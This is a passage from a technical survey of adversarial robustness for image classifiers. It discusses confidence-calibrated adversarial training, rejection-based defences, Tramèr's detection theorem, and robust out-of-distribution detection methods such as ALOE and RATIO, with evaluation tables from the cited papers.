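CCAT changes both the attack and the labels. Its attack looks for the perturbation δ that gives any single wrong class the highest possible probability:

max over δ of [ max over k ≠ y of pₖ(x + δ) ]

The attack used in ordinary adversarial training minimises the probability of the correct class, which is a poor way to get past a confidence threshold. Suppose there are ten classes and the threshold is 60%. A perturbation that gives the correct class 1% and each of the others 11% has a very high loss, but the classifier rejects the input because no class reaches 60%. A perturbation that gives the correct class 30% and one wrong class 70% has a much lower loss, yet the classifier accepts the wrong answer.

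For each attacked image, CCAT mixes the true label with an even spread over all K classes:

targetₖ = λ · (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others) + (1 − λ) / K

λ = (1 − min(1, size of δ / ε))^ρ

This resembles label smoothing, except that the amount of smoothing depends on the size of the perturbation. The exponent ρ sets how quickly λ, the weight on the true label, falls as the perturbation grows. Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10. If the perturbation is a tenth of ε, λ is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. With ten classes, the target for the correct class is then 0.349 + 0.651/10, or 41.4%, and the target for every other class is 6.5%.

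| Size of the perturbation | λ | Target for the correct class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 ε | 0.349 | 41.4% | 6.5% |
| 0.25 ε | 0.056 | 15.1% | 9.4% |
| 0.5 ε | 0.001 | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| ε | 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Despite its name, the method does not aim for calibration in the usual sense. A network that met the 41.4% target exactly would classify all those images correctly, so it would be underconfident on them by almost 59 percentage points.

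Half of each training batch consists of attacked images, and the rest are clean images with their ordinary labels, which train the network to classify correctly.

After training, the developer picks the highest confidence threshold that still accepts at least 99% of correctly classified clean images, using 1,000 held-out images. The threshold was about 60% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The choice of threshold does not depend on any attack, so the same procedure works for ordinary adversarial training.

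### An example with two points

Stutz and colleagues use a problem with only two possible inputs to argue that CCAT avoids a conflict built into ordinary adversarial training. The input x = 0 always belongs to class 2, and x = ε always belongs to class 1. An attacker who can shift an input by ε can turn either one into the other.

Suppose 60% of inputs lie at x = 0 and 40% at x = ε. Ordinary adversarial training penalises the worst case for each input, and the total penalty is smallest when the network gives the same probabilities at both points. The optimal network therefore predicts class 2 everywhere with 60% confidence, and misclassifies the inputs at x = ε even without an attack. Training on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images leads to the same solution. In general, the clean error equals the share of the rarer class.

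CCAT gives an even target to any input that has moved the full distance ε. At x = 0, the network therefore sees clean inputs with the label "class 2" and attacked inputs from the other point with a target of 50% for each class. The clean ones make up 60% of the total, so the best probability for class 2 is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%

At x = ε, the same calculation gives class 1 a probability of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. The network now classifies both points correctly. It does so for any split between the classes, because λ reaches zero at ε.

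Stutz and colleagues present this as a case where CCAT achieves both accuracy and robustness, but their proof covers only clean accuracy. An attacker who moves an input from x = 0 to x = ε creates an exact copy of a genuine class 1 input, so no confidence threshold can reject the copy and keep the original. CCAT gets every attacked input wrong in this case, while ordinary adversarial training gets 60% of them right.

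The example is also a doubtful model of photographs, because *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* found that images of different classes lie much further apart than ε. Even so, CCAT was much more accurate than ordinary adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10 images. Its error before rejection was 10.1%, compared with 19.4% for ordinary adversarial training and 8.3% for a standard network. A simpler explanation is that CCAT trains the network only to be uncertain about strongly perturbed images, which is easier than classifying them.

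### Results in the original evaluation

To measure robustness with a threshold, Stutz and colleagues adapted the usual robust test error:

robust error after rejection = (inputs with an accepted wrong answer) / (inputs with any accepted answer)

The error rate is the number of images with an accepted wrong answer divided by the number with at least one accepted version, and both counts cover every version the attacker can produce. If 980 of 1,000 images have at least one accepted version, and the attacker finds an accepted wrong answer for 392 of them, the error rate is 40%. A clean image that the network accepts and misclassifies also counts as an error, but rejecting a perturbed image does not.

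The CCAT and ordinary adversarial training (AT) models use the same small network, ResNet-20, and were trained only on l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.03. They were then tested against several other threat models. The l1 limit applies to the sum of all changes, and the l0 limit to the number of changed pixels. The frame attack can repaint a border three pixels wide. TRADES is a published model with roughly ten times as many weights. All rows except the first give the error after rejection.

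| | SVHN, AT | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, AT | CIFAR-10, CCAT | CIFAR-10, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error before rejection | 5.9% | 2.9% | 19.4% | 10.1% | 15.2% |
| l-infinity 0.03 (used in training) | 48.3% | 39.1% | 59.9% | 68.4% | 43.5% |
| l-infinity 0.06 | 87.1% | 53.1% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 81.0% |
| l2, limit 2 | 99.5% | 29.0% | 98.3% | 52.2% | 70.9% |
| l1, limit 24 | 99.8% | 31.7% | 98.0% | 58.8% | 96.9% |
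| l0, 10 pixels | 89.4% | 3.5% | 72.3% | 23.0% | 36.9% |
| Frame | 26.0% | 3.7% | 79.6% | 66.1% | 72.1% |

Against the attack used in training, CCAT did better than AT on SVHN and worse on CIFAR-10, where TRADES did far better than both. The size of the TRADES network may explain part of its lead. CCAT's main advantage is under the other threat models, where AT loses most of its robustness.

The l2 errors for CCAT are too low, though. The largest perturbation allowed under l-infinity changes every pixel value by 0.03, which gives an l2 length of about 1.7. This is below the l2 limit of 2, so an l2 attacker can use every perturbation available to an l-infinity attacker, and many more. The error should therefore be at least about as high under l2, but it falls from 39.1% to 29.0% on SVHN and from 68.4% to 52.2% on CIFAR-10. The l2 attacks must have missed errors that the l-infinity attacks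 found.

Even allowing for any small difference in the number of accepted images between the two tests, the true l2 errors must be at least about 38% and 61%. The results for AT and TRADES rise from l-infinity to l2, as they should. CCAT may still be the best of the three under l2, but by a smaller margin than the table shows.

### Why the evaluation needed 84 attack runs

Stutz and colleagues ran seven kinds of l-infinity attack with 84 restarts in total and, for each image, kept the wrong answer with the highest confidence. On SVHN, the strongest single run against CCAT produced an error of 23.6% and the second strongest 13.7%, but all runs combined reached 39.1% because different runs succeeded on different images. For adversarial training with half-clean batches, a single run reached 52.1%, close to the combined 56.0%.

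The settings of each run mattered just as much. The strongest attack was a version of PGD that maximises the confidence in a wrong class. It also uses backtracking, which means that it keeps a step only if the step raises this confidence and otherwise shrinks the step size. These are the errors that single runs of this attack produced for CCAT on SVHN:

| Starting point | Steps | Backtracking | Error after rejection |
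|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 200 | Yes | 5.0% |
| Unaltered image | 1,000 | Yes | 22.8% |
| Unaltered image | 2,000 | Yes | 23.3% |
| Random perturbation | 2,000 | Yes | 5.2% |
| Unaltered image | 300 | No | 2.6% |

Stopping the attack at 200 steps would have made CCAT look almost perfectly robust. The likely cause is that CCAT's training target is practically uniform from half of ε outwards. The trained network's output is therefore nearly flat there, and an attack that starts from a random perturbation has hardly any gradient to follow. Near the unaltered image, confidence changes steeply and the gradient is more informative.

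Stutz and colleagues take the need for many runs as a sign that CCAT is harder to attack. That need also makes the 39.1% less certain, because when each new run finds errors that the others missed, further runs or better attacks may well find more.

CCAT's robustness depends entirely on the confidence threshold. Without rejection, its robust error under the confidence-maximising attack was 91.0% on SVHN and 95.0% on CIFAR-10. With rejection, it fell to 38.5% and 63.0%. For adversarial training with half-clean batches, rejection only lowered robust error from 56.9% to 54.9% on SVHN and from 61.3% to 60.9% on CIFAR-10.

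A stricter confidence threshold reduced CCAT's combined error only slightly. Accepting 98% of correctly classified clean images instead of 99% lowered the error from 39.1% to 37.6% on SVHN and from 68.4% to 67.9% on CIFAR-10.

### Is rejecting easier than classifying?

Rejection looks like the easier task, because the classifier only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited. A detector here means a classifier that can also reject, and it handles an image successfully if it classifies the clean version correctly and never accepts a wrong answer within distance ε. Any such detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and withstands attacks of size ε/2:

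1. Run the detector on the input, which an attacker may have altered by up to ε/2. If the detector accepts it, return the detector's answer.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all inputs within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and return the answer for that one.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within ε/2 of the perturbed one and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts a wrong answer, so the new classifier is right.

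Conversely, a classifier that withstands attacks of size ε/2 can be used to build a detector for attacks of size ε. The detector rejects every input that has a differently classified point within ε/2. Suppose an attacker moves an image by ε and changes the classifier's answer. The point halfway between the original and attacked images is within ε/2 of the original, so the classifier still labels it correctly. That point is also within ε/2 of the attacked image, which the classifier labels incorrectly, so the detector rejects the attacked image. The drawback is that the detector also rejects clean images within ε/2 of a decision boundary.

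Neither construction is practical, because searching every nearby input of a deep network would take far too long, but neither needs extra training data. Tramèr argues that lack of data limits today's robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. Researchers should therefore be as surprised by an impressive detector as by an impressive classifier that is robust at half the distance.

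Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector was claimed to be 75% accurate against l2 attacks of size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known model reached 30%. Tramèr attributes these results mainly to evaluations with fixed attacks that did not try to fool the detector. The theorem does not prove that the 12 claims are false, but later attacks broke many of these detectors.

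CCAT is not among the 14, and it passes the test. Its 68.4% error on CIFAR-10 at 0.03 means that it handled about 32% of images successfully. This implies a classifier with about 32% robust accuracy at about 4/255, well below the 79% of the best model in Tramèr's comparison. The l2 result also passes. It implies about 48% robust accuracy at a distance of 1, which is plausible because the best model had 66% at 0.85 and 36% at 1.35. But the comparison with l-infinity shows that the l2 result is wrong, so passing the test is weak evidence that an evaluation was strong enough.

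The theorem leaves some room for rejection to help. A classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 implies a detector that succeeds on 79% of images at 8/255, when the best classifiers barely reached 67% at that distance. For methods with mathematical guarantees, practice already matches the theory closely. Tramèr cites a classifier with 39% guaranteed accuracy at 4/255 and an efficient detector with 37% at 8/255.

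### Rectified rejection

Confidence can be high even when the prediction is wrong. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) propose estimating the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class instead, which they call true confidence. If true confidence were known, it would perfectly separate right from wrong predictions among inputs with confidence above 50%. When the prediction is right, true confidence equals confidence, so it is also above 50%. When the prediction is wrong, the predicted class has more than half of the probability, which leaves less than half for the correct class.

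Nobody knows the correct class of a new input, so Pang and colleagues train a small additional network to estimate a correction factor A between 0 and 1. The rectified confidence is

rectified confidence = confidence × A

The ideal A is the probability of the correct class divided by the confidence, which is 1 when the answer is right. Pang and colleagues prove that if A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ), then rectified confidence is above 50% for right answers and below 50% for wrong ones.

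With ξ = 0.2, for example, A may be off by up to 0.1, and confidence must be above 55.6%. For a right answer, A is at least 0.9, so the rectified confidence is above 55.6% × 0.9 = 50%. For a wrong answer with 60% confidence, the correct class has a probability of at most 40%, and the error in A adds at most 60% × 0.1 = 6 points, so the rectified confidence is at most 46%.

The theorem assumes that A is nearly right on the attacked input, and an attacker can try to make A wrong too. The user cannot check the assumption, because the error in A depends on the unknown correct class. Pang and colleagues also note that in one of their experiments, only about half of the attacked inputs received high enough confidence for the guarantee to apply.

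In practice, rectified confidence was slightly better than ordinary confidence. The following table gives the accuracy among accepted answers for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to reject at most 5% of correct answers. The multi-target attack tries each wrong class in turn.

| Training and rejection | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | Multi-target, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, confidence | 86.1% | 57.6% | 37.6% | 53.7% |
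| TRADES, rectified confidence | 86.5% | 58.5% | 38.1% | 54.8% |
| CCAT, confidence | 92.4% | 51.7% | 45.1% | 34.2% |
| CCAT, rectified confidence | 94.1% | 53.9% | 48.0% | 36.5% |

CCAT is again the most accurate on clean images, and it does better than TRADES against PGD perturbations twice as large as those used in training. But the multi-target attack lowers CCAT's accuracy from 51.7% to 34.2%, while TRADES loses only about 4 points. None of these attacks was designed to account for the threshold, and one that was might lower CCAT's accuracy further.

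Pang and colleagues also designed attacks against their own method. In one test, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the classifier's answer and also raised the rectified confidence above the median for training images. It was about two and a half times as large as the smallest perturbation that only had to change the answer. Attacks on a rival rejection method needed almost the same increase. The test probably overstates the protection, because a real attacker only has to pass a threshold that nearly all correctly classified images pass, which is lower than the median.

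Low confidence works better as a filter when no attacker is searching for confident errors. Pang and colleagues found that CCAT had higher accuracy than TRADES on all ten kinds of corrupted image, including fog (76.3% against 63.5%) and altered contrast (56.0% against 45.2%). Stutz and colleagues found that CCAT had an error rate of 8.5% on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images it accepted, compared with 12.3% for a standard network and 19.6% for ordinary adversarial training. These error rates exclude rejected images, so they do not show how many corrupted images each network accepted.

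### When rejection has a cost

So far, rejecting a perturbed image has counted as a success. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object that rejection often causes problems of its own. For example, if a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a human may need to step in. They argue that a classifier should not reject slightly changed images that it could have classified correctly, although rejecting heavily changed ones is reasonable.

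CCAT does poorly by this standard. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it rejected only 1.8% of clean images, but Chen and colleagues could make it reject 99.3% of test images with perturbations of at most 0.02. This follows from how CCAT sets its training targets. With the ε = 0.3 used for MNIST, the target probability for the correct class has already dropped to 55% at a perturbation of 0.02.

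In their metric, the total robust loss, the attacker can aim for either an accepted wrong answer, which has a loss of 1, or a rejection, whose loss depends on the size of the perturbation. In the simplest version, a rejection has a loss of 1 if the perturbation is at most a chosen fraction of ε, and 0 otherwise. If that fraction is zero, a rejection adds to the loss only when the image is clean. The next table shows the total robust loss, as a percentage, for attacks of the size used in training. In each pair, the first number is for a fraction of zero and the second is for a fraction of 5%.

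| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence | 8.4 / 8.5 | 53.9 / 53.9 | 50.0 / 50.1 |
| TRADES, confidence | 6.0 / 6.1 | 47.1 / 47.2 | 50.0 / 50.0 |
| CCAT, confidence | 16.8 / 92.6 | 54.7 / 100 | 72.3 / 100 |
| Adversarial training, rectified confidence | 8.8 / 8.8 | 55.2 / 55.2 | 51.2 / 51.3 |
| TRADES, consistency check | 4.2 / 4.2 | 38.0 / 38.0 | 42.9 / 42.9 |

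The second number is harsher on CCAT than it may look, at least for the two colour datasets. There ε = 8/255, so 5% of ε is 0.4/255, which is less than half a step in an ordinary image file with 256 brightness levels. An attacker who has to submit such a file could not make so small a change. On MNIST, 5% of ε is almost four steps, so the objection still applies.

The first number is more damaging to CCAT because CCAT still does worst on MNIST and CIFAR-10 even though this measure hardly penalises rejection. CCAT also loses the advantage it had on SVHN in its original evaluation. For SVHN attacks twice as large as those in training, Stutz and colleagues reported an error of 53.1% for CCAT, while Chen and colleagues measured a loss of 94.5%. Their figures for ordinary adversarial training in the same test were similar, at 87.1% and 88.2%.

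Chen and colleagues attribute CCAT's poor results to their stronger attacks, and the alternative explanations are less convincing. Their loss also counts rejected clean images, but there are too few of these to explain a gap of 41 points. Their threshold rejects up to 5% of correctly classified clean images instead of 1%, which should make it harder for attacks to succeed. However, they retrained the networks, only once each, so part of the gap could come from differences in training.

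CCAT kept some of its advantage on MNIST. Against perturbations of 0.4, larger than any in training, its loss was 24.5% when rejecting perturbed images carried no penalty, while ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and rectified rejection all had a loss of 100%.

The method that Chen and colleagues propose, shown in the last row of the table, runs a short PGD attack on each input and rejects the input if the predicted class changes. It does not use a confidence threshold. It is a practical approximation of Tramèr's second construction, with a much smaller search radius.

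The rejection radius determines which perturbations the classifier accepts. Suppose that every image in a two-class problem is at least 0.75 ε from the decision boundary, and that the classifier rejects anything within 0.25 ε of the boundary. A perturbation of up to 0.5 ε leaves an image at least 0.25 ε from the boundary on the correct side, so the classifier still answers correctly. A perturbation of ε can move an image at most 0.25 ε past the boundary, so the classifier rejects any image that crosses it. A larger radius would stop stronger attacks but would also reject more images with small perturbations.

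On CIFAR-10, the check used a radius of 0.0055, about a sixth of ε, and reduced the loss of TRADES from 50.0% to 42.9%. Chen and colleagues tested it with attacks that search for confident wrong answers that also pass the check. The classifier succeeded on 57.2% of images under these attacks and on 61.5% under AutoAttack, which ignores rejection. The check needs ten extra forward and backward passes per input, so it is far slower than comparing confidence with a threshold.

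## Does adversarial training help a classifier recognise unfamiliar inputs?

Ordinary adversarial training usually makes a classifier somewhat worse at using low confidence to recognise unfamiliar images. If an attacker alters those images, an adversarially trained classifier does much better than a standard one, but still little better than chance. Training on examples of unfamiliar images, including attacked ones, improves detection considerably, but tends to leave the classifier underconfident on the images it was built for.

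### Detection without an attacker

The usual test mixes images from the classifier's own test set with images from another dataset, and the AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two.

Croce and colleagues tested how well the CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench detect out-of-distribution inputs, using CIFAR-100, SVHN and a collection of textures as the unfamiliar data. Training against l-infinity perturbations generally lowered the AUROC, while models trained against l2 perturbations scored about the same as standard models. Extra training data could improve detection in standard models but brought no similar gain in robust ones.

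On ImageNet, training against larger l2 perturbations did raise the error rate. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, tested eight ResNet-50 networks trained against l2 perturbations of different sizes. They set a confidence threshold that accepts 99% of correctly classified training images, then counted wrong answers above it and right answers below it as errors. Training with small perturbations barely changed the error rate, but at ε = 1 it was 15.32 percentage points higher than for a normally trained network. A standard ResNet-50 elsewhere in the study had an error rate of 31.6%, so the ε = 1 network's was probably near 47%.

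Perturbation size alone cannot explain why the two studies disagree about l2 training. Detection suffered more in the ImageNet networks, even though their training was milder when measured by the average change to each colour value. An ImageNet network typically receives 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so an l2 perturbation of length 1, spread evenly across these values, changes each by only 0.7/255. On a smaller CIFAR-10 image, the RobustBench limit of 0.5 allows an evenly spread change of 2.3/255 per value.

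The two studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Only four of the eight ImageNet test sets contain unfamiliar classes. The other four contain ImageNet classes, some of them in corrupted photographs or drawings. On those four, an error means that the network accepted an image it had misclassified or rejected one it had classified correctly. Adversarial training normally lowers accuracy, which leaves more wrong answers to reject, so the error rate can rise even if the network recognises unfamiliar classes as well as before.

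The RobustBench comparison has a different weakness: its models come from many projects that used different training data and methods. The most robust l2 model was more accurate on clean images than the standard model (95.7% against 94.8%), so better training may have hidden a drawback of robustness.

A more closely matched comparison supports this explanation. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, trained standard and l2-robust networks with the same architecture and mostly the same settings. The table gives clean accuracy, followed by AUROC averaged over five or six OOD datasets. The smaller and larger training limits were 0.25 and 0.5, except on Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class version of ImageNet, where they were 1.75 and 3.5.

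| Training dataset | Standard | Smaller perturbations | Larger perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2%, 0.942 | 94.0%, 0.927 | 90.8%, 0.889 |
| SVHN | 97.3%, 0.969 | 96.7%, 0.970 | 94.4%, 0.910 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5%, 0.840 | 75.8%, 0.794 | 70.6%, 0.756 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 96.6%, 0.929 | 95.5%, 0.858 | 93.5%, 0.838 |

With the larger limit, detection got worse on all four datasets. So l2 training does make detection worse, though only slightly on CIFAR-10 and SVHN when the perturbations are small. The usual l-infinity limit of 8/255 allows perturbations more than three times as long as an l2 limit of 0.5, which may be why the l-infinity models in RobustBench did worse.

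Lost accuracy probably explains some of the damage. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) cite earlier work in which networks that classified familiar images more accurately also recognised unfamiliar classes better. But lost accuracy does not explain all of the damage, because on Restricted ImageNet, training with the smaller perturbations lowered accuracy by only about 1 point, while the AUROC fell by 0.07.

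### Why lower confidence does not improve detection

Adversarial training lowers a classifier's confidence on familiar images as well as on OOD images. Detection depends on confidence being higher on familiar images than on OOD ones, so a less confident network is not necessarily better at it.

Suppose a standard network has 99%, 95% and 80% confidence on three familiar images, and 85%, 60% and 50% on three OOD images. The familiar image has the higher confidence in eight of the nine pairs of one familiar and one OOD image, so the AUROC is 0.89. A robust network has 85%, 65% and 45% confidence on the same familiar images, and 60%, 50% and 40% on the OOD images. Its mean confidence on OOD images is 15 points lower, but the familiar image has the higher confidence in only seven of the nine pairs, so its AUROC is 0.78.

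The CIFAR-10 networks that Augustin and colleagues trained show the same effect. After temperature scaling, mean confidence on OOD images was 62.0% for the standard network and 55.8% for the robust network trained with the larger perturbations. Both networks had a low ECE, so their mean confidence on familiar images must have been close to their accuracy, at about 96% for the standard network and about 91% for the robust one. The gap in mean confidence between familiar and OOD images was therefore about 34 points for the standard network and 35 for the robust one. The robust network was still worse at detecting OOD images, so its confidences on familiar and OOD images must have overlapped more.

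Nobody has fully explained the greater overlap. One possible reason is that robust networks, as Seguin and colleagues observed, give their highest confidence mainly to objects on plain backgrounds. A cluttered photograph of a familiar class could then get lower confidence than a simple picture of something unfamiliar. A result from Lyons Keenan and colleagues is consistent with this explanation but does not test it. Their TRADES network trained on CIFAR-10 had its lowest AUROC, 0.52, on MNIST, whose handwritten digits stand on an empty background. Its AUROC on the other five OOD datasets was between 0.72 and 0.80.

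Good calibration on familiar images does not ensure good detection of unfamiliar ones either. Augustin and colleagues also tested a published l2 model by Engstrom and colleagues, apparently the one that had an ECE of 1.41% in RobustBench. Its AUROC on uniform random noise was 0.46, so it was often more confident in noise than in photographs of the classes it had learned.

### Attacks on unfamiliar images

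An attacker can also perturb an OOD image until the classifier confidently assigns it to a known class. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, tested how well adversarial training protects against this. They took a CIFAR-10 network trained against l-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 and attacked it with perturbations of the same size. For each image, they picked a random class other than the network's current prediction and counted the attack as a success if the network then predicted that class.

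| Starting image | Attacks that reached the chosen class | Mean confidence when successful |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 22.9% | 81% |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 78% |
| Photographs from the internet | 46.3% | 80% |
| VOC12 (photographs of objects) | 54.9% | 79% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.9% | 86% |
| MNIST | 5.1% | 60% |

The attack succeeded almost four times as often starting from noise as from CIFAR-10 images, and about twice as often starting from ordinary photographs. The difference was far greater for a network adversarially trained on MNIST, where attacks succeeded from 1.5% of MNIST images but from at least 95% of images in every other dataset.

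These figures depend on which class the attack targets. When it targeted the class to which the CIFAR-10 network assigned the lowest probability, it succeeded from 7.1% of noise images and 5.1% of CIFAR-10 images, so most of the difference disappeared. But an attacker who only wants to get past a confidence threshold can target whichever class is easiest to reach. The results for random classes are therefore closer to the actual risk, and may understate it.

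Adversarial training still helps compared with standard training. Augustin and colleagues searched for the perturbation of each OOD image, up to an l2 length of 1, that gave the highest confidence. This reduced the AUROC of their standard CIFAR-10 network from 0.942 to 0.016, so attacked OOD images almost always had higher confidence than clean familiar ones. Their robust network, trained with perturbations of up to 0.5, had an AUROC of 0.574 under the same attack.

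### Why training on familiar images leaves a gap

The adversarial training loss covers only the training images and the inputs within ε of them. The network may also be smooth around OOD images, but the loss does not require low confidence there.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues illustrate the gap with a two-dimensional problem. Two squares near the centre of the plane contain the two known classes, and two squares in opposite corners contain outliers, which serve as the OOD training examples. An attacker can move any point by up to ε in each coordinate. The groups remain separate even after these moves, so a network could correctly classify every point from the known classes and detect every outlier.

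They trained a small network in four ways, each time teaching it to be confident in the central squares and uncertain in the corners:

- With no attacks in training, the network handled every clean point correctly, but an attacker could push some points across both the classification boundary and the detection boundary.
- With attacks on the known classes only, it classified every perturbed point from those classes correctly, but some perturbed outliers passed as familiar.
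- With attacks on the outliers only, it recognised the perturbed outliers but did not withstand attacks on the known classes.
- With attacks on both, it made no errors on any allowed perturbation.

The second network failed even though its training included clean outliers. Ordinary adversarial training has no outliers at all.

Perfect detection may not be possible in practice, but the example shows that a classifier can be robust on familiar inputs without being robust on OOD ones. It also shows why a detector has to withstand both attacks that raise the confidence on an OOD image to get it accepted and attacks that lower the confidence on a familiar image to get it rejected.

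Sehwag and colleagues added an eleventh class for OOD images and included 5,000 such images in adversarial training. When these images came from ImageNet, the success rate of attacks that started from other ImageNet images fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. The training also gave some protection against attacks that started from OOD datasets the network had not seen.

### ACET, ALOE and RATIO

Most other remedies keep the original classes and train for low confidence on outliers. The simplest is outlier exposure, which gives each outlier the same target probability for every class. Its loss for an outlier x′ is

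Lᵤ(x′) = −(1/K) · Σₖ log pₖ(x′)

With ten classes, this loss is lowest, at about 2.30, when every class has a probability of 10%. It rises to 2.67 when one class has 50% and to 4.06 when one class has 90%, with the other classes sharing the rest equally. Outlier exposure is effective against clean out-of-distribution images but offers almost no protection against attacked ones.

**ACET** (adversarial confidence enhanced training) extends the low-confidence target to the neighbourhood of each outlier:

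L(x, y) + λ · max over δ of Lᵤ(x′ + δ)

L(x, y) is the ordinary loss on a clean familiar image, and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The original version used smoothed noise as outliers and penalised the highest log-confidence directly. Augustin and colleagues used the loss above and real photographs from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, which makes the training task much harder.

**ALOE** (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure) attacks the familiar images as well. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, minimise

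max over δ of L(x + δ, y) + λ · max over δ′ of Lᵤ(x′ + δ′)

The first term protects familiar images from false rejection. If its value for an image is at most 0.1, the correct class has a probability of at least exp(−0.1), or about 90%, under every allowed perturbation, so confidence cannot fall below 90%. The second term makes it harder to raise the classifier's confidence on an outlier.

When both familiar and unfamiliar images were perturbed by up to 1/255, ALOE had an AUROC of 0.91 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.67 for ordinary adversarial training and 0.25 for outlier exposure. ALOE's accuracy on unperturbed images was 93.9%, against 94.1% for a standard network. On CIFAR-100 the accuracy gap was larger, at 71.6% against 75.3%, and ALOE's AUROC under attack was only 0.61.

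The drop on CIFAR-10 was small because the perturbations were limited to an eighth of the usual size. With a limit of 4/255, ALOE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.76. The attack also took only ten steps, so these values may be too high.

ALOE rarely detects ordinary adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images by up to 1/255 to make a classifier misclassify them, then set the detectors to reject 5% of clean images. ALOE rejected 8.9% of the perturbed images, and the other detectors rejected at most 13%. Chen and colleagues consider this the right behaviour, because a slightly altered photograph of a cat still belongs to a familiar class. A detector for OOD inputs therefore can't replace robust classification.

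**RATIO** (robustness via adversarial training on in- and out-distribution) has essentially the same objective as ALOE, but Augustin and colleagues use l2 perturbations and allow larger ones around outliers than around familiar images. The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with the perturbation limit for familiar images in brackets. The limit for outliers in ACET and RATIO is 1. The last column gives the AUROC when an attacker may change the OOD images by up to 1.

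| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 0.5 | AUROC, clean | AUROC, OOD images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.942 | 0.016 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.965 | 0.087 |
| Adversarial training (0.5) | 90.8% | 70.4% | 0.889 | 0.574 |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 0.947 | 0.819 |
| RATIO (0.25) | 93.5% | 70.5% | 0.950 | 0.843 |
| RATIO (0.5) | 91.1% | 73.3% | 0.956 | 0.836 |

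RATIO did better than ordinary adversarial training in every column. Its clean accuracy was 2.7 or 5.1 points lower than a standard network's, depending on the limit.

Surprisingly, ACET reached 52.3% robust accuracy without training on attacked versions of familiar images. Augustin and colleagues suggest that training on attacked outliers teaches a network to ignore misleading details in general, and that this carries over to familiar images. They also found that RATIO was most robust at the end of training, whereas ordinary adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which robustness peaks earlier and then declines. The extra images may be the reason, which would fit Rice and colleagues' finding that more data reduces robust overfitting.

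ACET was difficult to train. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the training attack eventually stopped finding confident outliers, and the network ended up with about 10% confidence even on familiar images. Augustin and colleagues had to switch to a ResNet-18, so the ACET row comes from a different architecture than the others. They could not get ACET to work on CIFAR-100. RATIO did not have these problems, apparently because the attacks on familiar images stabilised the training.

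The benefit of training on outliers also depends on how unfamiliar the test images are. RATIO networks trained on CIFAR-100 had an average AUROC of 0.87, against 0.84 for a standard network, but much of that advantage came from images of noise and classrooms. When the OOD images were CIFAR-10 photographs, which look much more like the training data, the RATIO network with the smaller limit had a lower AUROC than the standard network, 0.73 against 0.81.

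### Outliers cause underconfidence on familiar images

Training with outliers greatly worsened calibration when Augustin and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same classes as CIFAR-10. The two RATIO networks, which were trained with outliers, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 25% and 26%. Their best temperatures were 0.41 and 0.43, so they were heavily underconfident. The corresponding networks with ordinary adversarial training had an ECE of 2.0% and 4.3%, with best temperatures slightly above 1.

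RATIO can make a classifier underconfident on familiar images because half the clean or attacked images in a training batch are outliers. Suppose an image is equally likely to be a familiar cat or an outlier. The target for "cat" is 100% in the first case and 10% in the second, so the best prediction is 55%. If the network is then given only familiar images, that prediction is too low.

Whether this counts as poor calibration depends on which inputs the network will receive in use. Augustin and colleagues also computed the ECE on an equal mix of CIFAR-10 and OOD images, with random labels for the OOD images. Switching to this mix raised the ECE of the network with ordinary adversarial training from 1.1% to 24.2% and lowered that of a RATIO network from 20.0% to 6.6%.

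On SVHN, the RATIO networks had ECEs of only 1.2% and 3.3% before temperature scaling, because house numbers look so different from the outlier photographs that few images are ambiguous. On CIFAR-10.1, temperature scaling lowered the RATIO networks' ECE to about 5%, still well above the 1.0% that networks with ordinary adversarial training reached. Scaling has only a minor effect on detection, so a developer who expects mostly familiar images can correct much of the underconfidence and keep the benefit of training on outliers.

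### ATD and HALO

The adversarially trained discriminator (ATD) method trains a separate network, the discriminator, to tell familiar images from outliers. The discriminator uses the internal features of an already trained robust classifier, not the classifier's confidence. A generator, trained at the same time as the discriminator, supplies additional artificial outliers.

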